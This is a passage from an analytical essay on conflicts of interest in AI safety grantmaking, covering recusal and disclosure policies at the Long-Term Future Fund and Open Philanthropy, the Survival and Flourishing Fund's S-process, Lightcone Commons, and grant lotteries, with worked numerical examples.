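Larks didn't discuss privacy, the best reason for the 2017 decision. A researcher who applies for a grant hasn't agreed to have her past relationships made public. But a funder could protect her by publishing only that the evaluator had a close personal tie and that somebody else reviewed the grant. It could also publish yearly totals of such cases.

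With the disclosures gone, the public also lost the closest thing it had to a count of ties. In the month of the change, a GitHub user, riceissa (2017), matched a list of 202 Open Philanthropy grants against a database of the funder's disclosures. Twenty-six of the grants (13%) had a disclosure, including those to OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. Judging by the recipients, about 11 of the 202 grants were for AI work, and six of those had a disclosure, compared with 20 of the other 191 (10%).

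That is a large gap, though eleven grants are very few, and the AI staff may have reported weak ties more carefully than their colleagues in areas such as criminal justice. The gap is still some evidence that ties were unusually common in AI grantmaking. Nobody can update the figure from public information.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's draft rules

Habryka's draft took the opposite approach to Open Philanthropy's. He expected the fund to make a significant fraction of its grants to people its managers already had a relationship with, so he wanted few conflicts to lead to recusal. To compensate, the fund would be very open about its conflicts.

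The draft required recusal for close relatives and for current romantic or sexual partners, including relationships that had ended within the past year. A manager could still vote in cases involving housemates or older relationships, but the fund would publish the tie if it made the grant. Habryka tried to give exact thresholds. A past relationship might count as substantial after more than three dates or two weeks. A friendship was close if the two people spent about four hours a month together, alone or in a small group. Working together counted if the project took more than 50 hours or had at least $10,000 at stake.

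The draft would have supplemented a narrower set of rules, mainly on financial and professional ties, that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), then the fund's parent organisation, was also still drafting. CEA's rules covered a manager's "own organisation", which included any organisation that employed the manager or had done so in the past 12 months, any that employed a close relative or partner, and any where the manager was a director, had a substantial financial interest or reasonably expected to work in future. A manager couldn't propose, argue for or vote on a grant to such an organisation, but could argue against the grant and answer colleagues' questions neutrally.

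Including expected future employers is a good idea, and Coefficient's list of relationships omits them. But CEA's rules didn't stop a manager from voting on applications from his organisation's competitors, even though his organisation might gain if they were rejected. This matters for a fund whose managers mostly worked on the same kinds of projects as its applicants. Habryka's draft mentioned competition only as a reason for a manager to lean towards disclosure. It also provided no public disclosure for rejected applications, because the fund didn't reveal who had applied, so the public wouldn't learn if a manager had helped to reject a competitor's proposal.

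Several commenters disliked the idea of publishing people's romantic histories. One worried that it would discourage applicants, and another that a policy that kept mentioning sex and drugs would put off donors. Habryka answered that these relationships were a common source of real conflicts and that vague policies had failed to deal with them. The draft also let a manager keep an old relationship private by not voting, since the fund generally wouldn't publish recusals.

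### Which policy did the fund adopt?

The draft doesn't seem to have taken effect as written. In 2023, Wise still called it a draft and listed it separately from the policy of EA Funds, the part of CEA that ran the Long-Term Future Fund. By May 2022, EA Funds had posted a working version of its internal policy and confirmed that it was the latest.

The working version largely reversed Habryka's approach. A manager with a relationship that could seriously bias her judgement, or appear to, should tell the fund's chair and by default take no part in the discussion or vote. She should also give up access to the evaluation document so that her colleagues could speak freely. They could still ask her for information, as they would any referee. The fund didn't have to publish either the conflict or the recusal.

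The table compares both versions with the personal practice that Linch Zhang, a manager, described in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*.

| Relationship with the applicant | Habryka's draft, 2020 | EA Funds working policy, by 2022 | Zhang's practice, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current partner | Recuse | Recuse, with the vote hidden from the manager | Always recuse |
| Close relative | Recuse | Recuse if it could cause serious bias | Not stated |
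| Partner until over a year ago | May vote, but the fund publishes the tie | Recuse if it could cause serious bias | Not stated |
| Housemate | May vote, but the fund publishes the tie | Recuse by default | Very likely recuse |
| Close friend | Disclose | Recuse by default | Probably recuse |
| Other friend | Nothing required | Recuse if it could cause serious bias | Disclose |
| Current employer | Recuse, under CEA's draft rules | Recuse by default | Very likely recuse |

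In practice, the policy was less strict than the table suggests. EA Funds often advised managers with a conflict to carry on as usual, or to join the discussion without voting. If recusal left nobody able to assess an application, the fund would consider passing it to another good funder. If that was too difficult, EA Funds preferred a decision by someone with a conflict to no decision or a much worse one. The chair and the director of EA Funds first had to discuss any such case carefully.

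The written rules gave critics who wanted more recusal most of what they asked for, but those who wanted public disclosure got less than Habryka had offered. The fund was also becoming less open in general. Zhang wrote in 2022 that its reputation for extreme transparency was probably going away. A departing chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had fairly little insight into how the fund currently worked. Donors could no longer count on seeing which conflicts had come up or what the managers had done about them.

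Some funders require much less. Wise quotes an unnamed grantmaking programme whose rules let evaluators propose grants to friends, colleagues, employees and even themselves. It screened these proposals more carefully, and the main conflict it considered insurmountable was a grant to an evaluator's romantic partner.

### The argument over recusal

The comments on the draft contain the best public debate about whether the benefits of recusal outweigh its drawbacks. One commenter thought it obvious that a close friend or active collaborator should withdraw. Ozzie Gooen suggested that the fund could have one person deal with an applicant and another make the decision, as employers do when someone recommends a friend for a job. He added that the friends would also be more comfortable, because they would worry less about being judged.

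Habryka replied that usually only one or two managers understood a project well enough to assess it, and that they were also the most likely to have a conflict. All the managers were part-time, so together they could spend at most about an hour in total on each grant. If the knowledgeable manager withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or take her word for it. If they took her word, they would be voting mostly on their trust in her, and the fund would look more independent than it was.

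He also thought recusal created bad incentives. If a manager got to know a promising project well or worked closely with it, the project would lose its best advocate at the fund and she would lose her vote on it. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. By his account, staff at Open Philanthropy had worked on the projects that grew into it and knew more about it than anyone else who could have evaluated the grants. He didn't expect that they had recused themselves.

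Jonas Vollmer, who later ran EA Funds, saw few downsides to recusal, because the other managers could still vote for the grant and the recused manager could still tell them what she knew. The other managers would have to look into the application themselves, which Habryka had said he wanted anyway. Another critic argued that the policy would have achieved nothing if managers with serious conflicts made the decisions in practice.

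Habryka preferred to keep the conflicted manager involved while getting more references and making it easier for colleagues to veto the grant. He also considered giving her vote less weight. Vollmer thought vetoes were fragile because they relied on busy colleagues paying attention.

Much of this disagreement depends on how well one person can pass on what she knows to another. In the earlier example, the insider had a mean squared error of 61, even with her bias of 5, and the unbiased stranger had one of 100, so replacing her with him makes the decision worse. But if she first tells him everything she knows, and this reduces his random error from 10 to 7, his mean squared error falls to 49 and recusal improves the decision. Recusal helps in this example whenever his random error is below about 7.8.

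Facts such as "she finished her last two projects on time" are easy to pass on and check. A sense that someone has good research taste is much harder to convey or verify, and it may be what the insider cares about most. The insider could also be selective about which facts she shares, so the stranger would need to ask his own questions and speak to at least one referee she hadn't suggested. That takes time, and Habryka was right that his fund had little. The argument about time is much weaker at Coefficient, where investigations typically take one to three months.

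His point about incentives also works in the other direction, because if managers can vote on their friends' grants, applicants gain by befriending them. Wise wanted policies to avoid encouraging people to start or stay in a relationship because it might affect their funding. She recommended that when a manager has a serious tie to an applicant, the fund should tell the applicant that someone else will decide on any future applications.

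### How often would nobody be left to decide?

Habryka's worry depends on how many qualified evaluators a fund has. Suppose each evaluator independently has a 50% chance of a conflict with a given applicant. The chance that all *n* evaluators have a conflict is then 0.5 to the power *n*, which is 25% with two evaluators and about 3% with five.

Friendships with different evaluators aren't independent, however, because someone who is close to one has probably met the others at the same conferences or lived with them in the same group house. Suppose half the applicants are well connected and have a 0.9 probability of a tie to each evaluator, while the other half have a 0.1 probability. The average is still 0.5, but the results are very different.

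| Qualified evaluators | All conflicted, independent ties | All conflicted, clustered ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

If evaluators tend to have ties to the same applicants, all five of a fund's qualified evaluators could have a conflict in 30% of cases. Nearly all of these cases would involve well-connected applicants, whom the fund would then have to reject, send elsewhere or assess despite the conflicts. Hiring more evaluators from the same circle would lower the 30% only slowly. Adding one evaluator who has no ties to that circle, and a 10% chance of a conflict with any given applicant, would lower it to 3%.

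A probability of 0.5 would be far too high for a rule that covered only partners and close relatives. If each evaluator has that kind of tie to 2% of applicants, and the ties are independent, two evaluators would both have a tie to the same applicant in only 0.04% of cases. Even if the ties were heavily clustered, a fund could still be strict about these relationships. It is harder to decide how to treat friends, housemates and former colleagues, because those ties are so common.

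### How a public funder handles it

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has a much stricter rule for the scientists who review its grant applications. Under federal regulations, a reviewer generally has a conflict if the applicant is a colleague, mentor or student with whom they have done research or other significant professional work in the past three years. Family and financial ties count too. A reviewer with a conflict leaves the room while the panel discusses the application. If the applicant sits on the panel, the NIH sends the application to another one, because people who meet regularly may not be objective about one another.

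The Long-Term Future Fund's rules had no equivalent for a manager's own organisation. The manager would recuse himself, leaving the decision to his fellow managers, who might expect him to vote on their projects next time. The working policy allowed the fund to send an application elsewhere, but only if the recusal prevented a proper evaluation. Sending every application from a manager's own organisation to another funder would be an easy improvement, since these should make up a small share of the total.

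The NIH can be strict because it has thousands of reviewers to choose from, but its regulations allow an exception when it has no other practical way to get expert advice and the conflict is not serious enough to damage that advice. Coefficient's lawyers apply much the same test when they ask whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. The exception should rarely apply in a large field like cancer research, but in AI safety it could easily become the norm.

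Strict recusal doesn't guarantee an unbiased result, because the remaining reviewers may still favour applicants with ties to their recused colleague. The Swedish Medical Research Council barred reviewers from scoring applicants they had ties to, but Wennerås and Wold found that those applicants still got higher scores from the rest of the committee. The higher scores may have reflected loyalty to the recused reviewer, or good work that Wennerås and Wold couldn't measure.

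### Does disclosure improve decisions?

Disclosure should work if the people who hear about a conflict correct for it by the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). One group of volunteers saw each jar briefly from a distance and estimated the value of its coins, with a suggestion from an adviser who could study the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the incentive for high estimates.

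Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those with an incentive to go high suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about it and about $24 when they did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they made worse estimates and earned less, while the advisers earned more.

The researchers thought that advisers exaggerated partly to make up for the discount they expected, and partly because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. In the insider example, suppose disclosure leads the insider to increase her bias from 5 to 9, and her colleagues subtract only 3. The remaining bias is 6, and the mean squared error rises from 61 to 72, so the fund would have done better without the disclosure. These numbers are made up, but the experiment shows the same pattern.

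Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would imply they thought the adviser was dishonest. The pressure was weaker when they could decide in private. A fund manager who tells her colleagues that an applicant is a close friend might make it more awkward for them to vote no. This is a good reason for the rule that recused managers lose access to the evaluation document.

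An AI safety fund differs from these experiments in ways that probably make disclosure safer. The advisers and estimators were strangers with little reason to care about their reputations with each other. Fund managers work together for years, and one who kept overselling her friends' projects would lose influence. Her colleagues can also ask why she likes a project and check some of her answers. But they rarely learn a grant's true value, whereas an estimator can learn the number of coins in a jar within minutes. A manager could therefore oversell her friends' projects for a long time before anyone was sure of it.

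Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) ran three experiments with real money in which advisers could choose whether to accept a payment that gave them a conflict. When they had to disclose the conflict, more of them turned the payment down so that they could truthfully say they had none. Voluntary disclosure had a similar effect. Sah and Loewenstein concluded that disclosure can discourage conflicts because people dislike being seen as biased.

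Disclosure is likely to do the most good for conflicts that evaluators can avoid, because having to disclose a conflict gives them a reason to avoid it. They can turn down a seat on a grantee's board, sell shares, or not negotiate for a job with an organisation they are assessing, but they can't undo a long friendship because the friend has applied for a grant. Public disclosure is likely to work better, since an adviser who fears looking biased will worry more if more people can see the conflict. Coefficient's policy keeps disclosures internal.

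Some evaluators and funders already try to avoid conflicts. Zhang consciously tried not to become too friendly with grantees, so that he would have to recuse himself less often. Wise recommended that evaluators not date anyone they had given a grant to, at least until some time had passed and one of them had changed roles. In 2023 the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund agreed to step down as part of a separation from Open Philanthropy. In *EA Funds organisational update*, EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy. It hoped the separation would make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy, which disclosure in a grant report would have been very unlikely to do.

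### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, it had about $3.7 million left. Its managers gave a quarter, about $0.9 million, to the new Transformative AI Fund. They set aside the other $2.8 million or so for existing applicants and similar projects, to be distributed mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had recently started. The announcement didn't include the exact share that would go through the platform.

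There was a good argument for this plan. Donors had given to the Long-Term Future Fund because they trusted its managers, and some of those managers would help allocate the money in the platform's opening round. The platform had also imported the applications of everyone who had agreed to share them, so applicants wouldn't have to reapply.

Lightcone's waiver of its usual fees (3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators) was worth at most $140,000 on $2.8 million. It did not settle the larger questions of what else the platform gained and who would receive the remaining 95% or more of the money. The platform still gained money and attention for its opening round, and the announcement listed helping a new funding process get started as one of the plan's benefits. The reader who had welcomed the waiver worried about who would receive the money, although he thought such conflicts were inevitable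 and acceptable as long as everyone recognised them.

The announcement doesn't mention whether Habryka took part in choosing his own platform. Under the rules CEA drafted in 2020, a manager couldn't propose or vote for a grant to an organisation he worked for. Passing money through a platform isn't quite the same as giving it a grant, but the reason for the rule still applies. The manager who wrote the announcement planned to advise the Transformative AI Fund, so both destinations had a tie to someone at the closing fund. His advisory role may well be useful, and nothing suggests that it was the reason for the grant.

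The two funds could still answer the reader's objection by publishing their evaluators' ties to the recipients. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises quarterly reports on what that fund supports and why, and these could include the ties. Habryka's 2020 draft would have required the Long-Term Future Fund to name housemates and former partners among the people it funded, though not ordinary friends. EA Funds instead used a policy that made such disclosures optional.

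## Can the way evaluators' judgements are combined limit the effect of ties?

Disclosure and recusal deal with one evaluator at a time. A funder can also change how it combines evaluators' judgements, so that any one evaluator's favouritism affects less money. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores and funded applications that passed a threshold. Instead of using a threshold, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process gives each evaluator a share of the budget, and an algorithm spends that share according to the values that evaluator has stated.

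### How the algorithm divides the money

For each project, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. In the 2021 round, evaluators set each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bends in between. The software doesn't allow a curve to rise, so an evaluator can't value a project's second $100,000 more than its first.

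The algorithm then simulates the evaluators taking turns. On each turn, an evaluator gives $1,000 to the project where she thinks the next $1,000 would do the most good, given what it has already received from everyone. In 2021 she could also "hold" money for a later round.

The funder decides how much money each evaluator directs. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and the fund's longest-standing donor, draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. He settles their shares only at the end, so evaluators don't know while they work how much money they will control. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), he could also make some final adjustments to the grants.

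### An example with three evaluators and four projects

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each allocate $40,000, taking turns in that order and giving $10,000 at a time. The table shows how much each values the first $10,000 to each project. Every $10,000 a project receives, from anyone, lowers the value of the next $10,000 by one point, until it reaches zero.

| Evaluator | Theory | Testing | Policy | Course |
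|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 0 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 0 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

On her first turn, Ana gives $10,000 to Theory, which she values at 9. The next $10,000 to Theory is worth 8 to her, still more than anything else on her list. On her fourth turn, another $10,000 to Theory is worth 6 and Course is worth 5, so all her money goes to Theory. Ben spends all of his on Testing, and Chloe spends all of hers on Policy. Course gets nothing, although all three evaluators think it is decent and its average value is higher than Theory's.

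Now suppose the fund bars Ana from funding Theory because she knows its founder. Her next choice is Course, which remains her best option on all four turns.

| Method | Theory | Testing | Policy | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| S-process, Ana barred from Theory | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Same, but Chloe values Theory at 8.5 | $20,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
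| Algorithm applied to the average values | $10,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

Whether barring Ana improves the result depends on why she gave Theory a 9. If she would have given it a 1 without the friendship, barring her leads to the same grants as that score would have. If she gave it a 9 because she understood the work better than her colleagues, a good project loses all its funding.

Barring an evaluator reduces an applicant's funding less when a second evaluator also favours that applicant. In the third row, Chloe was always willing to fund Theory, but Ana's money had made that unnecessary. With Ana barred, Chloe pays for half of what Theory would have received, and Policy loses $20,000 even though nobody's opinion of Policy has changed. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has been an evaluator in four of the fund's rounds, found in 2021 that other evaluators often made up for a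 recusal in this way. But he also believed that his own recusal had cost one applicant, Lightcone, a decent amount of money. Lightcone still received a grant in that round, in which its head, Oliver Habryka, was also an evaluator.

### Why one champion is enough

The fund designed the S-process to back projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and it warns readers that the results don't represent the group's average opinion. This greatly helps unusual ideas. Suppose each of six evaluators independently has a 10% chance of being excited about an unusual proposal. The chance that at least one is excited is 47%, while the chance that a majority are is about 0.1%.

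The same feature helps a founder with one friend on the panel. If Ana's 9 reflects only friendship, it is worth $40,000 to Theory under the S-process, but only $10,000 if the fund averages the evaluators' values. Ben and Chloe can try to persuade her, but they can't outvote her, because their zeros don't affect how the algorithm spends her share.

Her share limits the damage, because she can't give her friend more than $40,000 however highly she rates him. Favouritism also leaves her less money for the other projects she likes, and that loss has probably grown. In 2021, each evaluator would have returned a substantial part of the money if left to spend all of it alone, so funding a friend's mediocre project took little away from other projects. But Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more money than the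 round had.

Evaluators have little power to stop a grant they consider harmful. The 2021 round at first let any one of them keep a grant off the public list, though the grant would still go ahead. They unanimously gave up this right, partly because not using it would have looked like approval of a grant. In 2025 they could publicly disown a recommendation instead. At least two did so for Ovelle Bio, which still received a recommendation of $667,000.

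The method also can't help an approach that no evaluator is enthusiastic about. If six evaluators dismiss an approach for the same reason, it has little more chance than it would with one. Mowshowitz wrote that the other evaluators in 2021 largely thought in effective altruist terms, and that organisations with explicit effective altruist branding received most of the $9.6 million, although the fund had no formal link to the movement.

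### Conflict votes, tracks and chance

At the start of a round, evaluators look through the list of applicants and declare their conflicts of interest. The others then vote on whether to bar each evaluator who declared one. Under the 2021 rules, a barred evaluator could answer questions about the applicant but could not otherwise join the discussion or fund the applicant.

Colleagues who vote know the field and can tell a passing acquaintance from a close friendship. But they have ties of their own, so unlike Coefficient's lawyers, each has some reason to be lenient in the hope of getting the same in return. The group did bar Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone when he wasn't sure the bar was necessary, which is a small piece of evidence against leniency.

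In 2021, Tallinn also drew up a list of suitable people, asked who was willing, and picked the final group using several rules of thumb and a source of randomness. He wanted a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning evaluators. Random selection makes it harder for applicants to befriend the right person in advance, but only if the pool is large. Suppose an applicant is close to six people in the pool and the fund draws six evaluators at random. The chance that at least one of those six friends is chosen is 48% with a pool of 60 people and 92% with a pool of 20.

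It is unclear whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund still does this. Mowshowitz wrote in July 2026 that the core process had stayed the same since 2021 except for a new preliminary round, but he didn't mention the random element. For its 2026 rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, the fund promised to select evaluators carefully for relevant expertise. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) named six of that year's twelve evaluators, and three of the six returned in 2025.

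The fund has tried to widen the panel's outlook by adding two specialised tracks, each with three evaluators. The Freedom Track looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track for ways to use AI to empower the disempowered. Evaluators in every track can fund any eligible application, so those in the specialised tracks can still fund a project that the main group dislikes.

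None of these safeguards covers the milder ties that help applicants most. Mowshowitz advised anyone seeking money from the fund in 2021 to associate with insiders without creating clear conflicts of interest. He disapproved of this approach but thought it worked. People who know insiders hear that they should apply and learn what evaluators want. Evaluators with little time rely on what they or their friends already know about an applicant. They are also more comfortable with people from their own community, whom they trust not to cause embarrassment.

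An applicant therefore does best if several evaluators have met and liked her but none is close enough to be barred. This may not lead to bad grants. In the Spanish promotion exams, weak ties seemed to give evaluators useful information, while strong ties mostly led to favouritism. But the advantage is unfair to applicants the evaluators haven't met, and a conflict vote can't fix that without barring evaluators from funding almost everyone they have met.

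### Who steered the money in 2025

The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, well above the $10–20 million the fund had planned. Tallinn was the only funder.

| Evaluators | Number | Planned | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
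| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | – | $3.58 million | – |

The *Synthetic Mean Recommender* is a simulated evaluator whose curves are an equally weighted average of everyone's. It gives some money to projects that many evaluators like moderately, such as Course in the example. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation. It also dilutes favouritism, because no evaluator has more than a twelfth of the influence over it. However, it controlled only about 10% of the money.

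The differences between tracks show how much depends on Tallinn's opinion of the evaluators. On average, a Freedom Track evaluator directed nearly eight times as much money as a Fairness Track evaluator. Tallinn may have had good reasons, but inviting evaluators with different views does little to diversify the ideas funded if the funder then lets some of them direct only 5% of the money. An evaluator's tie to Tallinn could also matter more than an applicant's tie to the evaluator.

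The published results list 88 recommendations. Leaving out the simulated evaluator, 33 of them received money from only one track, and nine received money from all three. This is consistent with a method in which one evaluator's support is enough for a project to be funded. Evaluators in the other tracks didn't necessarily dislike those 33 projects, since they may have wanted to fund them but found that someone else already had.

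At least two of the nine named evaluators worked for an organisation that received money in the same round. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, both in the Main Track, are the chief executive and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how superintelligent AI could go wrong. The round recommended $1.607 million for MIRI, its third-largest recommendation, though most of that depended on MIRI raising matching donations. The fund didn't publish evaluators' employers, board seats or side projects, so the true number may be higher. Three more evaluators were anonymous.

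About 97% of MIRI's money came from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track. This split would be expected if the fund barred Bourgon and Soares from evaluating MIRI and someone else supported it instead. But the results combine all the evaluators in a track, so outsiders can't see which of the three Freedom Track evaluators backed MIRI, whether any of them had a tie to it, or whom the fund barred. Evaluators may publish their own values if they protect applicants' privacy and colleagues' anonymity, but the fund doesn't publish them.

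The Survival and Flourishing Fund could measure the effect of ties without naming anyone, because it can rerun a finished round with different inputs. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* reports a simulation of the round with an extra $5 million, which the fund ran to show other donors which projects needed money. The fund could also ask evaluators which applicants they knew, rerun the round without their valuations of those applicants, and publish how much money would go to different applicants as a result. Critics would have much less to worry about if 2% of the money moved than if 40% did.

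### The strain of the 2026 round

For the main 2026 round, the fund planned to give $14–28 million across the three tracks, up from a planned $10–20 million in 2025. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of that round's evaluators complained that the work took far longer than the promised 30 hours, that the software was poor, and that he thought he had read no application in full. The head of the company that runs the process replied that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but needed to form opinions on only 50. Spending all 30 hours only on those 50 would allow 36 minutes for each. Mowshowitz often spent much longer than 30 hours and already knew many of the applicants, but he still felt short of time.

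Time pressure makes ties more valuable. An evaluator with half an hour can check a few facts about a stranger, but she may have years of impressions of someone she knows. Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that substantial reliance on heuristics (quick rules of thumb) had been inevitable in the previous two rounds.

Much of the selection also happens before the algorithm runs. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a *speculation grant*, a smaller, faster grant made by one of a group of people whom Tallinn or the fund's advisors trust. Over 95% of the applications that evaluators assessed in past rounds had one. In 2025, evaluators had about 120 proposals, and the published recommendations numbered 88, nearly three-quarters as many. The people who make speculation grants can stay anonymous, and the fund's public description of the 2026 round gives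 no conflict rule for them. Accounting for conflicts when evaluators' votes are combined therefore does little for an applicant who lacks connections and never reaches the evaluators.

It also does not address conflicts on the funder's side. In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Shapira (2026), a Main Track evaluator, described Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. METR, which assesses Anthropic's safety claims, was recommended for $548,000 from Tallinn in the 2025 round. An evaluator with such a stake might have to declare it, but Tallinn decides how much every evaluator can spend. As with Moskovitz's shares, nothing suggests that his stake influenced a grant.

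### Lightcone Commons and public regranting

Habryka's new platform uses the same basic method but opens it to any number of funders. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) lists seven evaluators for the first round, including Habryka himself, Mowshowitz, Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Another, Caleb Parikh, heads the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, each of which planned to contribute about $2 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million.

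Each evaluator ranks projects in the order she would fund them, and each funder can choose projects directly or defer to evaluators. When two people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one evaluator has $3 million and wants a project to receive $100,000, while another has $1 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, so the first evaluator pays $75,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second evaluator pays the remaining $50,000 alone. An evaluator therefore pays the whole cost of any project that only she wants to fund, including a friend's project.

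An evaluator could still save money by pretending not to care about a popular project and letting others pay for it. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who games the system will be too obvious to get away with it. That is plausible when evaluators know one another's views well, but a newcomer's gaming would be harder to spot.

Habryka's announcement contains no rule on conflicts of interest. It does not restrict which organisations evaluators may recommend, and nobody can block another person's grant. As written, it would let Soares recommend money for MIRI. The main check is that every funder and evaluator can see each evaluator's ranking by default, so funders could notice such a recommendation and stop deferring to him. They are much less likely to notice a friendship. Evaluators can also use pseudonyms, which makes ties harder to trace, though Habryka expects funders to trust such evaluators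 less.

He has a lot of influence himself, since he runs the platform, selects evaluators unless a funder brings their own, and recommends grants. His staff also give each application several star ratings before the evaluators read it, which could lead all the evaluators to make the same mistakes. He proposed public disclosure of close ties at the Long-Term Future Fund in 2020, so it is surprising that his own platform launched without a similar rule.

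Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them. If the first round gave out $20 million in equal shares through the seven evaluators, each would earn about $57,000, or less if large funders negotiated lower fees. The fee is the same whoever receives the grant, so it gives an evaluator no reason to favour a friend, and she would lose income if funders stopped trusting her. But the fee rewards her for agreeing with funders and for advising them to spend now instead of waiting.

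Manifund's regranting programme doesn't combine judgements. It gives each of its chosen evaluators, called regrantors, a budget to spend as they see fit, and posts their grants and reasons on its website. The criteria in *Who we'd like as regrantors* favour people with diverse networks, and allow for busy people if their day job brings them across good opportunities. The programme is therefore designed to use regrantors' ties, and one friend with a budget can be enough to get a grant. However, anyone can see who made the grant and ask how they know the recipient, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published results don't allow.

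## Would a lottery make selection fairer or more varied?

A funder can reduce the effect of friendships by changing how it combines evaluators' judgements, but favouritism can still decide who gets a grant as long as evaluators make the final choice. A lottery makes that choice at random, so neither friendship nor the evaluators' knowledge can affect it. Science funders in several countries have tried lotteries, mostly for small grants. No AI safety funder appears to have awarded grants this way, although the Survival and Flourishing Fund has used chance to help pick its evaluators.

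### Where a tie can still help

Lotteries differ in how much they leave to chance. The table draws partly on CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* (2026), a guide from a coalition that wants to reform how institutions assess research.

| Design | What the funder does | Where a tie to an evaluator can still help |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all eligible applicants | Draws winners from everyone who meets the formal rules | Hearing about the grants and knowing how to qualify |
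| Partial lottery | Draws winners from applications that pass a quality check | Passing the check |
| Tie-break | Funds the best applications, rejects the weakest and draws among those near the line | Moving up from the draw to certain funding |
| Lottery before review | Draws who may submit a full proposal, then reviews those proposals as usual | The whole review, for anyone who wins the draw |

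A partial lottery reduces the advantage of knowing an evaluator but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, with a funding bar of 60 and projects worth 65, a stranger had a 69% chance of a grant, and an acquaintance whom the evaluator favoured by 5 points had a 95% chance. If 60 is instead the bar for entering a draw that funds 36% of entrants, their chances fall to 25% and 34%. The acquaintance is still 1.4 times as likely as the stranger to get a grant.

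Without a draw, a funder that couldn't afford every project above 60 would have to raise its bar. At 67, the stranger would have a 42% chance of funding and the acquaintance 69%, which is 1.6 times as high. If the funder instead kept the draw and lowered the bar for entering it to 50, the stranger would pass 93% of the time and the acquaintance nearly always, so their chances of funding would be almost equal. But more weak projects would also enter the draw.

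An evaluator can also help a friend by failing other applicants. If 91 applications pass the check and the funder can afford 33, each has a 36% chance in the draw. If the evaluator gets 25 of the others failed, her friend's chance rises to 50%. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a small trial at the University of Leeds in which a reviewer noticed that passing more applications would lower the chances of those already in the draw. The reviewer said this hadn't changed any decisions, but a reviewer with a friend in the pool might be tempted to fail more applications.

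### Who applied and who won

The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, began a partial lottery for its £10,000 grants in 2022. Its fellows check whether each application is good enough, and a draw decides which of those that pass get funded. According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, applications rose from around 600 to over 1,100 in the most recent round, and about 60% have passed the check.

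Some of that rise might have happened anyway, so Thomas, Barnett and Emond (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, 2025) compared the scheme with two of the academy's fellowship programmes, before and after the change. They estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. Numbers rose in every demographic group they analysed, but disproportionately among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the academy and Barnett has argued publicly for lotteries, but the comparison is much better evidence than a simple count of applicants.

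The academy also gave more grants to researchers from ethnic minorities, largely because more of them applied. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. These figures imply that they were about 83% as likely as other applicants to win before the lottery was introduced and about 87% as likely afterwards, but rounding in the percentages could easily account for that difference. Even if their relative chances had stayed at 83%, their share of awards would have risen to about 16%.

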